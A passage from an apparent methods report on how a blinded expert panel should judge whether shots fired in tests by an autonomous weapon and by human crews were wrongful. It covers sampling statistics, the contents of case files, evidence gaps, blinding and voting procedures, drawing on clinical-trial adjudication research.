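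It is harder to decide which shots the panel doesn't need to review. A screen could flag every shot at someone the simulator lists as a civilian, every shot that injured a bystander and every shot without a required warning. It would still miss a case where the system fired at a real rocket launcher when its sensors had registered only a man and a van. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so the best option is to send the panel the flagged engagements and a random sample of the others.

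### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose the screen flags 320 of the system's 8,000 engagements. The panel also reviews a random 300 of the other 7,680 and finds none of them wrongful. The screen could still have missed some wrongful engagements. If it had missed 20, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 45% of the time.

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on how many wrongful engagements such a sample could have missed. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the failure rate in the whole group is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. If a share *p* of the unflagged engagements is wrongful, the chance that one randomly chosen file is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), and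 e^(−3) is about 0.05, so *pn* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 300 clean files, the ceiling is 1%, and 1% of 7,680 is about 77 missed wrongful engagements. That is the most the screen could plausibly have missed, and the true number may be zero. But 77 is large compared with the number of wrongful engagements the panel is likely to find. If the panel labels 36 of the flagged engagements wrongful, the known failure rate is 0.45%, but the organizers cannot rule out a rate of 1.4%. They should publish both figures.

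A larger sample lowers the ceiling. The table assumes that two reviewers spend half an hour each on every file and find nothing wrongful.

| Unflagged files reviewed | Ceiling on the wrongful rate | Most engagements the screen could have missed | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 77 | 300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 38 | 600 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 15 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 3,000 |

Increasing the number of files from 300 to 600 rules out 39 possible misses, while increasing it from 1,500 to 3,000 takes 1,500 hours of work and rules out only about seven more.

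The panel has fewer files to review if the organizers sample only the unflagged engagements in which someone fired. Suppose the log shows that nobody fired in 6,180 of the 7,680 unflagged engagements, which leaves 1,500 with shots. A random 300 of those, all clean, would again give a ceiling of 1%, but 1% of 1,500 is only 15 engagements. The organizers would need 1,500 files drawn at random from all 7,680, five times as many, to get the same assurance.

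The organizers could also have the panel check more files where the screen is most likely to fail. If the system fired within a second of detecting the target in 200 of the 1,500 shots, for example, the panel could read all 200, plus a random 300 of the remaining 1,300. If those 300 are clean, the ceiling on missed cases falls only from 15 to 13, but the panel has a better chance of finding a case the screen missed. The organizers must analyze the two groups separately, because the rule of three covers only the group that was randomly sampled. Clean files chosen because they looked suspicious would give no ceiling for the rest.

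The sample of crew engagements needs to be about as large as the system's, even though the crews have a quarter as many engagements, because the ceiling depends mainly on how many files the panel reads. If the panel read only 75 crew files and found them all clean, the ceiling would be 4%, too high for a useful comparison with the system.

If the panel finds one wrongful engagement in the original sample of 300, the best estimate is that the screen missed about 26, because each file in that sample represents about 26 unflagged engagements. The organizers therefore must not simply add one to the total. They should find out why the screen missed this engagement, add a rule that would have caught it, and run the new screen on every engagement, including the crews'. They then need a fresh random sample to test the new screen.

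All these ceilings depend on reviewers recognizing a wrongful engagement when they read about one. To help them, the coordinator should mix the sampled files with the flagged ones and not tell reviewers which are which, because a reviewer who knows a file wasn't flagged will expect to find nothing wrong.

### What goes into the file

Every file should have the same parts, whether or not the screen flagged the engagement. The table shows what each part would contain for the shot at the man with the tripod.

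| Part of the file | Contents | Main use on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Each camera feed as the system received it, up to the shot | Distinction |
| Internal record | The objects the system was tracking, how it classified the tube, and the software version | Distinction and precautions |
| Orders | The mission order, the rules of engagement, the warning of a rocket attack and any map that staff loaded | Rules of engagement and human order |
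| Timeline | When the man, the tube and the tripod's legs came into view, and when the weapon fired | Precautions |
| Alternatives | Other sensors, a loudspeaker or a smaller round, with the time each needed and the harm each might cause | Precautions and proportionality |
| Simulator's record | Who the man was, what he was holding and where everyone stood | Checking the scenario |

The coordinator withholds some of this from the reviewers while they judge the shot, most importantly the simulator's record of what the tube actually was.

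Reviewers must see the evidence exactly as the system received it. A technician who brightens the dusk video to help them might reveal three legs that the system could not have detected. Compressing the video to save space could blur legs that were clear in the original.

The timeline needs a single clock. If the camera's clock and the weapon's clock differ by three seconds, a four-second view of the legs can look like a one-second view, so a careless shot can look hurried.

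Some of the material for a case file should already exist in US programs. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to collect data on how well an autonomous system perceives its surroundings, processes what it perceives and carries out its tasks, and to document unexpected outcomes. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Organizers testing a weapon that uses either would have to write these requirements into the contract.

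The internal record is the hardest part to obtain. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools built into the system that log its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. With such a log, an engineer could tell whether the system mistook the tripod for a launcher because the camera failed or because its training data was poor. The guidebook warns that these tools are expensive and can produce an overwhelming amount of data, and that the logs may still not explain what an AI component did. It also acknowledges a lack of resources for the method. The manufacturer would have to install the tools before the first run, because nobody can reconstruct the log afterward.

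Human crews have no equivalent log. Their files can include radio traffic, footage from the gunner's sight, and the gunner's account of what he saw. The test staff should record that account before anyone tells him what was actually there, for example that the tube he saw was a tripod.

### Who assembles it and how gaps are marked

The panel's coordinator should assemble the files, as in clinical trials. Applied Clinical Trials' *Endpoint Adjudication of Events Charter Template* (2016), which a group of practitioners wrote because they knew of no official guidance, makes the coordinating center responsible for checking that each package is complete and lets reviewers request more information. In a weapons test, any document one reviewer receives should go to everyone judging the same engagement.

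The coordinator may need the manufacturer's engineers to extract the system's logs, because nobody else knows the format. The panel's sensor engineer should then compare the extract with the original data. The weapon's program office could be allowed to send documents to the coordinator but not to remove or rewrite anything in a file, which would follow a sensible US Navy rule. Under the *Test Reporting Handbook* (2021) of the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), testers show a program's manager their draft descriptions of performance problems, and the manager may supply further information but may not edit the drafts.

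OPTEVFOR also has a procedure for missing evidence that a panel could adapt. After a test, a scoring board checks, among other things, whether the system was properly configured and its operators were trained. It identifies missing, incomplete or unusable data and assesses how each "data gap" affects the evaluation. If a gap matters, the testers either record it as a limitation of the test or collect more data.

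The coordinator should mark each gap in the case file at the point in the timeline where it occurs, because a reviewer who receives a video that ends early may not realize that anything is missing. An entry might read, "Main camera: no recording for the last four seconds before the shot; storage fault; no backup found." If officials have withheld something because it is classified, the entry should give that as the reason.

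A recording is complete if it contains everything the system received, even if the image is poor. For example, if the camera showed only a dark bar a few pixels wide, a recording of that bar is complete. It would be incomplete if the system had received another four seconds of video that the reviewers cannot see.

The coordinator should search for missing data before anyone votes, and search equally hard for every file. Under the template, new evidence on a decided case leads to a fresh decision that replaces the old one. This is reasonable for honest corrections, but a manufacturer has reason to search its archives only after a label of "wrongful". If late evidence comes only from those searches, it will mostly overturn "wrongful" labels and lower the measured failure rate.

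### When missing documents decide the case

Heart-failure trials show how much incomplete files can matter. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) combined seven trials with 46,691 patients. Doctors at the trial sites reported hospitalizations for heart failure, and committees that did not know which treatment a patient received reviewed each report. The committees confirmed between 61.6% and 88.0% of these hospitalizations, depending on the trial.

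In most of the trials, patients whose reported hospitalizations the committees rejected did not live longer than those whose hospitalizations the committees confirmed. Longer survival might have been expected if the rejected reports had been false alarms. In PARADIGM-HF, the third largest of the seven trials, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed hospitalization and 36.4% after a rejected one, compared with 14.2% of patients with no reported hospitalization. The clearest exception was ASTRONAUT, a smaller trial, in which 30.0% died after a confirmed hospitalization and 18.9% after a rejected one.

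Similar death rates do not prove that the committees were wrong. As Wandel and colleagues acknowledge, patients with heart failure are more likely to die after any hospital stay. Trials also encourage doctors to report anything suspicious, so a committee should reject some reports. More direct evidence comes from the PARAGON-HF trial, where nearly 92% of the rejections were attributed to inadequate documents. The trial's official result was borderline, but when experts reviewed its cases again under less strict criteria, the result nominally favored the drug.

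Across the seven trials, the committees' decisions generally made little difference to the drugs' estimated effects, and Wandel and colleagues suggest that some trials could do without a committee. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employed several of the paper's contributors, and drug companies would save money by dropping committees. The finding is still plausible, because missing documents in a blinded trial should affect both treatment groups about equally. In a weapons test, missing documents could bias the comparison between the crews and the system if the crews' records have more gaps.

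The charter should require reviewers to label an engagement "unresolved", rather than "not wrongful", when there is not enough evidence to judge it. The model ballot makes this mistake easy, because in question 6 reviewers answer only whether it is more likely than not that firing was unreasonable or broke an order. A reviewer who has no footage of the last four seconds can honestly answer no, and the engagement then counts as cleared.

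Also asking reviewers, just before they choose a label, whether the file contains the evidence needed to judge the shot would prevent this. If it does not, the reviewer labels the engagement unresolved and names the missing item. The reviewer can still condemn the shot without the first camera's recording if a second camera clearly shows the tripod's legs. But missing footage alone should not count for or against the system or crew.

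Suppose 30 of the 320 flagged files lack a usable recording, and the panel labels 36 of the other 290 wrongful. Labeling the 30 "not wrongful" would give a failure rate of 0.45%, as if reviewers had examined those shots and found them acceptable. If wrongful shots were as common in the incomplete files as in the complete ones, the 30 files would contain about four more. They could contain many more if the recorder tended to fail in the same conditions that caused the system to make errors, such as heavy smoke.

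Gaps in the random sample matter even more. If ten of the 300 unflagged files lack footage and the panel finds no wrongful shots in the other 290, it still doesn't know whether the ten contain any. A single wrongful shot among them would represent about 26 engagements that the screen had missed.

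## Concealing which system acted and what happened afterwards

While reviewers judge a shot, the coordinator should hide from them whether software or a human crew fired, which developer built the software, and what the shot turned out to hit. These details can mislead reviewers, who don't need them to vote because the charter requires them to hold the system and the crews to the same standard and to judge each shot by the information available when it was fired.

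### Software and soldiers making the same choice

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz surveyed people about a dilemma in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, and canceling would risk a terrorist attack. More than 80% of participants thought the decision-maker should launch, whether human or machine. But they blamed the human pilot less for launching than for canceling, and did not make the same allowance for the machines. The researchers argue that this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, whose approval helps justify the launch, and are slower to see a machine that way.

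These results come from laypeople and concern blame, which a panel doesn't assign. Also, only 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and only 51% about the drone. Still, military reviewers may be even more willing than laypeople to make allowances for a soldier, because they have spent their careers in a chain of command.

The bias can take different forms. In an earlier experiment, *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues described a runaway train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more if it did not. A reviewer with similar expectations might condemn software for a shot they would excuse in a soldier, or think the software too cautious for holding fire. Organizers therefore can't correct the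 labels afterward with a fixed adjustment for prejudice against machines.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, a set of five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. The students knew everything the physician knew, but they rated his thinking as better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but the outcomes still affected those ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with almost 700 online participants and found the same bias.

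A panel should withhold the outcome from reviewers instead of telling them to disregard it. The case file already contains the information the system or crew had, so the surveyor's death adds no evidence about whether the shot was reasonable. Baron and Hershey's students also had the information available to the decision-maker, and they still could not ignore the outcome. Outside a test, judging by results can make sense when an observer has no other information, such as when all they know about a surgeon is that the surgeon's patients keep dying.

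The two biases may also reinforce each other. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) compared reactions to people and machines across dozens of scenarios and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If reviewers do the same, they will count a surveyor's death more heavily against software than against a gunner who meant well.

### What blinding changes in clinical trials

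No one appears to have tested blinded review on weapons engagements. Medical researchers have tested it many times, and their results at first seem to conflict.

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others did not. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgments with room for interpretation. Assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by an average of 36%, measured by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 4% to 57% given in a later review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*.

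Assessors produced this exaggeration by misclassifying only 3% of patients in the median trial. A similar bias could distort a weapons test. Suppose reviewers who did not know who had fired would label 36 of the system's 320 flagged engagements wrongful. If knowing led them to label ten more wrongful, about 3% of the 320, the system's reported failure rate would rise from 0.45% to 0.58%, while the crews' rate would stay the same.

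Knowing the treatment can also bias assessors against it. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* found that unblinded assessors typically exaggerated a new treatment's benefit by about 27%, but favored the older treatment by a comparable amount in trials that compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for an eye infection.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled comparisons within 83 trials and found a smaller exaggeration, 14%. Comparisons between trials were less consistent, and the one analysis that adjusted for other differences between the trials found no clear effect. Comparisons within trials deserve more weight, because differences in patients or hospitals are much less likely to explain their results. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), who surveyed this kind of research, also concluded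 that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects when the outcome is subjective.

The evidence on the other side comes from Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, which combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients. In each trial, both local staff and a central committee had assessed the same subjective outcome. On average, the two sets of assessments gave the same estimate of the treatment's effect. The ratio between the estimates was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

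The table gives the treatment's estimated effect in four trials that show how this can happen. A ratio below 1 favors the treatment, and a lower ratio means a larger benefit.

| Trial | Could local assessors tell who had which treatment? | Effect by local assessment | Effect by committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| POINT (stroke prevention) | Unlikely, since the trial was double-blind | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| INTEGRATE (stomach and esophageal cancer) | Sometimes, from side effects such as a rash | 0.39 | 0.40 |
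| MR CLEAN (stroke treatment) | Sometimes, if a patient mentioned it | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| REVASCAT (stroke treatment) | More easily, since they worked at the trial sites | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The POINT trial had 4,881 patients, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* that the adjudication committee and the local doctors agreed on about 91% of the main outcomes. Their disagreements hardly changed the result because they were spread across both treatment groups.

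The MR CLEAN trial is a harder test of the case for a committee. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) describes how one research nurse phoned all 500 patients and scored their disability. No one told her who had received the treatment, but patients could reveal it. Neurologists then scored written reports of the calls, with any sign of the treatment removed. They changed 10.6% of the nurse's scores, in nearly equal proportions in the treated and untreated groups. But the neurologists read only what the nurse had written down. If she had unconsciously recorded more complaints from untreated patients, that bias would have affected their scores too, and they could not have detected it.

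In REVASCAT, local staff estimated a larger benefit than the committee did. Bias would produce such a difference, but this one is well within the trial's margin of error, so it is weak evidence of bias.

Blinding mainly prevents errors that favor one group, rather than random errors. If local doctors don't know who received the drug, they can't favor it, and a committee has little bias left to remove. If they do know, even a few errors can matter. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed 12 studies and found no trial whose result would have changed without a committee. But their simulations showed that misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients in one group's favor could change a result. If the errors were random, local staff in one simulated trial would have had to misclassify 65% of events to change the result.

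The Cochrane review gives some support to this explanation, though less than its summary suggests. Local assessors knew the treatment in only 12 of its 47 trials. In two of these, the committee reviewed events that someone other than these assessors had identified, and the assessors' estimate was more favorable to the new treatment than the committee's. In the other ten, the committee saw only the events that the unblinded assessors had picked out, and the committee's estimate was more favorable. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the results differed significantly between the two types of trial.

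The type of outcome matters too. In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied trials in which everyone knew the treatment. Local doctors overestimated by about 5% how long drugs held back the disease, but did not overestimate how often tumors shrank. Doctors judge both outcomes from scans using fixed criteria, which may limit the influence of their expectations. The true bias could be larger, since only 92 of the 149 reports that used both kinds of assessor for the first outcome gave usable results from both.

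Deciding whether an engagement was "wrongful" leaves more room for the assessor's expectations than measuring a tumor does. The closest medical judgment in Godolphin and colleagues' review is whether a treatment caused a patient's complication, and local doctors and a committee agreed on that only 54% of the time. The test staff who would otherwise label the engagements also know who fired. Blinded review is most useful when the judgment is subjective and the usual assessors know who acted, and both conditions hold in a weapons test.

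However, blinding the panel will not correct evidence that someone else has already biased. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no difference in reported harm between those with blinded and unblinded assessors, even for subjective outcomes. But the estimates differed by about a third when patients or health workers, who first notice and report side effects, knew the treatment. In a weapons test, the people who summarize runs or decide which ones to flag have the same role, so wherever possible they should not know who fired.

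### Putting every run in one format

Reviewers should receive the system's and the crews' engagements shuffled together, in files that look the same. A confidence score or a gunner's wording would reveal whether the system or a crew fired, even if the word "software" were deleted.

One clerk should rewrite the software's logs and the gunners' accounts using the same set of phrases, and another should check that the meaning hasn't changed. The coordinator keeps the originals. The table lists the main giveaways in the checkpoint test.

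| Giveaway | What reviewers see instead | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence score or a gunner's own words | "Identified the tube as a weapon" | How sure the software or gunner was |
| Boxes and aiming marks drawn over the video | The plain camera feed | Where the software or gunner was aiming |
| The developer's name, version numbers and labels for objects | A random case number and a shared vocabulary | Nothing they need to vote |
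| Radio chatter among the crew | A list of messages received, with times | Tone of voice |
| The delay between seeing the tube and firing | Nothing until they have answered the distinction question | Nothing, once the timeline is opened |

Losing the confidence score does little damage, because reviewers judge the recording itself.

The developer's identity matters most when a test compares two companies' weapons, or a new version with an old one. The studies above do not cover this kind of bias, but a reviewer may have seen one weapon perform badly at a demonstration, and removing its name takes almost no effort. An unusual camera or a distinctive object label is harder to hide, so the sensor engineer should check some converted files for anything a specialist would recognize.

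Camera movement can reveal who fired, and it is the hardest clue to remove. A gunner's sight wobbles, while a motorized camera swings smoothly from one object to the next. Cropping every frame around the same point would steady the picture, but it could cut out a bystander at the edge of the view. If an edit would remove something that could affect the vote, the coordinator should leave the video unedited and accept that some reviewers will guess who fired.

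### Two stages and two votes

The coordinator should release each file in two stages. Reviewers first see the evidence up to the shot, then vote. They learn which system fired and what the shot hit only after they have voted.

In the dusk version of the tripod case, the first stage contains the video of the dark bar, the orders, the warning about a rocket attack and a list of the other available checks. The video stops when the weapon fires. A reviewer might decide that a trained operator could have believed the bar was a launcher, that there was no time for a useful check, and that the probability of a wrongful shot is 30%. The reviewer labels the engagement not wrongful, and the coordinator locks the vote. The reviewer learns only after this that software fired the weapon and that the dead man was a surveyor.

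Under the same procedure, reviewers vote on a shot fired without evidence before they learn that it stopped an attack, so its lucky result can't influence their judgment.

The second stage is still useful because reviewers need to know the result to answer the ballot's question about whether a human order contributed to a bad one. Engineers can use the full log to find out why the software misread the tube. A reviewer may also notice a mistake in the first file, such as a missing camera feed, in which case the coordinator should correct the file and give it to a reviewer who has not seen the outcome.

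After learning the outcome, reviewers should also record whether they would choose a different label. Only the first vote counts toward the label; the second is used to measure outcome bias within the panel. Suppose 12 of 100 "not wrongful" votes change to "wrongful" after reviewers learn that a civilian died, but only one in 100 changes after they learn that the target was an attacker. The organizers would then know roughly how much an earlier disclosure would have biased the votes.

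*Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar sequence in a cancer trial, INTEGRATE. Independent radiologists first read scans without knowing which tumors the local doctors had chosen to measure, then saw those choices and checked the measurements. In a sample of 20 patients, most initial disagreements disappeared once the radiologists had this information. They may have needed it, or may have deferred to the local doctors. Recording the answers given before and after at least shows where someone changed their mind.

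The system and the crews go through the same scenes many times, so a reviewer who learns that one tube was a tripod will recognize it in the next file, a problem that these trials did not have. The coordinator should hold back the second stage until the panel has voted on every engagement from that scenario. The testers should also write a matching version of each scene, in which the same van arrives at the same hour but the tube is a launcher, so that reviewers who recognize the van cannot infer from it what the tube is.

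Answering the ballot's first question, whether the scenario was realistic, requires the simulator's record of what the man was holding, so a reviewer who checks the tripod scenario should not vote on any engagement in it. The sensor engineer and a substitute reviewer could do the check instead, before anyone reads the files.

### When reviewers need the timing

One objection to this concealment is that it hides facts reviewers need, above all the timing. A shot 0.3 seconds after the tube appeared may be reckless or the only way to stop a rocket. But no human gunner reacts that fast, so anyone who sees the figure knows that software fired.

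Distinguishing the time available from the time used partly solves this problem. The time available depends on the scene. If the man could have raised a launcher and fired within four seconds, software and soldiers would have had the same four-second limit, so telling reviewers the limit does not reveal which one acted. Reviewers can use it to decide whether a loudspeaker warning was practical.

Reviewers must see the time used before the vote ends, because a system that fired after 0.3 seconds when it had four gave up the chance to look again. They should first answer the distinction question from the view that the system or crew had just before the shot. The coordinator should then lock that answer and release the timeline for the question about precautions. A very short delay may reveal that software acted, but by then it can't influence the reviewers' answer about what the tube looked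 like.

Information about sensor limits can also reveal which system acted. Reviewers must know that the camera showed only a bar a few pixels wide, but they can see this in the video without knowing whose camera it was. A radar return is more revealing if only the system has radar. Giving the crews' vehicles the same sensors would fix this and make the comparison fairer, but it could be expensive, and the test would no longer show how the crews perform with their normal equipment. If the organizers decide against it, they should report the engagements with radar data separately, because reviewers probably knew who fired in those.

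Some reviewers may object that a machine should face a different standard, which they cannot apply without knowing who or what fired. That objection belongs in the drafting of the charter. If a reviewer still wants to know who fired after the charter has set a single standard, the answer might affect how they apply it, and blinding is meant to prevent that.

### Asking reviewers to guess

Organizers can test the blinding by asking each reviewer to guess, after the first vote is locked, whether software or a crew fired. Van der Ende and colleagues recommend routine checks of this kind for trials with incompletely blinded assessors, although MR CLEAN did not include one. They note that in a trial with two equal groups, assessors should not identify the treatment correctly in significantly more than 50% of cases.

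That benchmark is wrong for a campaign in which 80% of the runs are the system's, because a reviewer with no information who always guesses "system" will be right 80% of the time. If the files have the same mix, only a score clearly above 80% indicates a leak. With 100 files, a reviewer with no information would get 87 or more right less than 5% of the time, so 87 is a reasonable alarm level.

The mix in the panel's files may be different, because the screen removes most of the engagements. The panel in the earlier example reads 320 flagged and 300 unflagged files from the system. If the screen flags the same share of the crews' runs, the panel also reads 80 flagged files from the crews and 300 from the random sample. The system then accounts for 620 of the 1,000 files, and a panelist who always guesses "system" scores 62%.

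Even with the right baseline, a total score can hide a serious leak. Suppose a reviewer guesses "system" for 80% of the system's files and 40% of the crews' files. The reviewer can partly tell them apart. But with 80 system files and 20 crew files, the reviewer gets 64 and 12 right, for a total of 76, while always guessing "system" would get 80 right.

To fix this, the organizers can collect a guess on every file and then score a random 50 system files and 50 crew files. Someone who always guesses "system" now scores 50. The reviewer who can partly tell them apart correctly identifies 40 system files and 30 crew files, for a total of 70. A reviewer with no information has less than a 5% chance of scoring 59 or more, so 59 becomes the alarm level.

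A score below 59 does not prove that the blinding worked. A reviewer who guesses correctly 55% of the time would stay below the alarm level in about three out of four tests of this size. With 200 files of each kind, the alarm level falls to 217 out of 400, or about 54%, and that reviewer would reach it more often than not.

Researchers often use the Bang index instead, which is the share of correct guesses in a group minus the share of wrong ones. A reviewer who always guesses "system" scores 1 on the system's files and −1 on the crews', and the two cancel out. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, which reports a small trial with Swiss graduate students, used the index to test three outcome assessors. Their combined score was −0.01, almost exactly what random guessing would produce. But one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, so the researchers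 could not calculate an index for that person. A weapons panel should require each reviewer to guess and ask separately how confident they are.

The organizers should score each reviewer's guesses separately, because a group average could hide one operator who recognizes the system's camera. They should also ask for the reason behind each guess. If a reviewer mentions that the timestamps have three decimal places, the clerk can fix the format before the next batch. If a reviewer says "No soldier would have fired at that," the clue is the system's behavior, which formatting can't hide. That reviewer may also be guessing "system" because the shot looked bad, so a link between guesses of "system" and labels of "wrongful" would not prove prejudice.

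An experiment could test whether panelists' labels depend on who they believe fired. Before the campaign, the organizers could give 40 practice files in the common format to everyone who has applied to the panel. For each file, a random half of the applicants would read that software had fired, and the other half that a crew had. The evidence would otherwise be identical, so a consistent difference in the labels could come only from what the applicants had been told about who fired. The organizers would have to tell the applicants afterward that some of the descriptions were false, and leave the practice files out of the count.

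## Independent votes, discussion and Delphi rounds

After several reviewers have read the same file, the panel must combine their answers into one label. It can count votes cast independently, let the reviewers discuss the file before voting, or circulate their reasons anonymously and ask them to vote again.

Under any of these methods, each reviewer should record a label, a probability and reasons before hearing from anyone else, because a reviewer who has already heard a colonel's opinion can no longer give an independent one. The panel can add discussion later.

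### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose three reviewers read the file on an acceptable shot, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly condemning it. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, since there are three possible pairs, and the chance that all three err is 0.1³ = 0.001. Kahan and colleagues use this example and get the same total, a majority error of 2.8%. But if the three always err on the same files, the majority error is 10%, the same as for a single reviewer.

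The table applies the statistical model from Kahan and colleagues' simulations to reviewers who each err 10% of the time. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make a colleague's mistake on the same file more likely, and 1 means that they always err together. Real panels fall somewhere between the two.

| Correlation between reviewers' mistakes | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
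|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between reviewers' errors matters just as much when the reviewers are more accurate. If one reviewer read all the system's engagements and mislabeled 1% of the acceptable shots as wrongful, the result would be about 80 false labels. Three independent reviewers with the same error rate would produce about two. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would produce about 67.

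Kahan and colleagues measured the benefit of extra reviewers by a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. When each reviewer erred 20% of the time and the correlation between reviewers was 0.1, going from one reviewer to three raised power from 40.1% to 55.9%. Going from five to seven added only 3.7 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.9, the second and third reviewers added almost nothing. They concluded that trials rarely gain much from more than three reviewers, because published correlations between experts tend to exceed 0.5.

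The published figures, such as 0.50 to 0.83 for specialists reading videos of the bowel, don't fully support that last step. They measure how often reviewers give the same answer, including when both are right. Suppose half the patients in a trial had an event, and two reviewers each independently misjudged 10% of patients. They would agree on 82% of patients, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, even though their mistakes were unrelated. A fourth and fifth reviewer could therefore be more useful than Kahan and colleagues suggest. Organizers can find out only by testing reviewers on files with known answers and checking whether they get the same ones wrong.

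Majority voting also can't correct errors when a file misleads most reviewers. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of getting a deceptive case wrong, the majority vote will be wrong 65% of the time with three reviewers and 68% with five.

### Shared training and shared mistakes

Military reviewers may have had the same training. If a checkpoint course teaches soldiers to treat any long tube coming out of a van as a rocket launcher, everyone who took it may excuse the shooting of a man unloading a tripod for the same reason. Adding more graduates of that course to the panel would add no new information.

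Nobody appears to have measured how often military reviewers make the same mistakes. The closest evidence comes from panels that rate medical treatments. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) reports that panels drawn from one specialty generally approve a procedure for more kinds of patients than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the physicians who perform the procedure rate it highest, those in related specialties come next, and primary care doctors rate it lowest. Operators could similarly be lenient about the kind of shot they were trained to take. These studies show that ratings differ by specialty, but not which specialty was right or whether its members erred on the same cases.

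Shared training doesn't make officers interchangeable, either. The officers surveyed in *Unreliable Protection* disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths an attack could justify.

Given this uncertainty, mixing professions is a sensible precaution. Kahan and colleagues studied a similar choice, between doctors at the trial site and outside experts, when organizers do not know which group makes fewer mistakes. Across a range of scenarios, combining one site doctor with two outside experts was rarely much worse than the best option, and it was the best when one group missed fewer events and the other raised fewer false alarms. Lawyers and operators might complement each other in the same way if lawyers tend to condemn too many shots and operators too few.

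### What discussion can add and spoil

Voting without discussion loses information when only one reviewer has noticed something. Suppose a single frame of the dusk video shows a headlight between the tripod's legs. One reviewer sees it and votes "wrongful", while the other four miss it and vote "not wrongful". The majority then outvotes the reviewer with the best-supported opinion. If that reviewer could tell the others which frame to look at, the others could check it themselves.

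Discussion can also make a panel worse. A captain may hesitate to contradict a colonel, and an operator who speaks confidently about rocket launchers may persuade two lawyers who had good reasons to disagree. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey, a researcher at RAND, describes three problems with meetings. The people who talk the most have the most influence, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves individual or group interests rather than helping to solve the problem. Members also feel pressure to conform, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in experiments where people went along with a group's wrong answer.

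Kahan and colleagues modeled this trade-off. They assumed that three reviewers each erred 20% of the time and that their errors had a correlation of 0.5, then varied how much discussion changed both figures. Discussion helped when it made individual reviewers more accurate, unless the improvement was small and the correlation rose steeply. In the simulation, cutting each reviewer's error rate from 20% to 19% while raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the majority's error rate from 18.4% to 18.9%. They advise using either independent votes or discussion, whichever is likely to produce fewer errors, but they could not determine from the simulation which that is.

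### Experiments comparing discussion with averaging

Dalkey's experiments address that question. His team asked students to estimate figures they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965.

In one experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions through discussion and ten through questionnaires. In the discussions, the students followed a set procedure of listing what they knew, trying several ways of estimating the answer and seeking a consensus. For the questionnaires, they worked in separate cubicles and answered four times, and between rounds they saw the group's median and the range covering the middle half of its answers. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion consensus was closer on seven. If the two methods were equally accurate, questionnaires would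 still come out ahead on at least 13 questions about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence against discussion.

The other experiment had 23 participants. They first answered 20 questions alone, then saw a summary of the group's answers and answered again. The group's median became more accurate on eight questions, less accurate on four and stayed the same on eight. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave final answers. This time, the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight.

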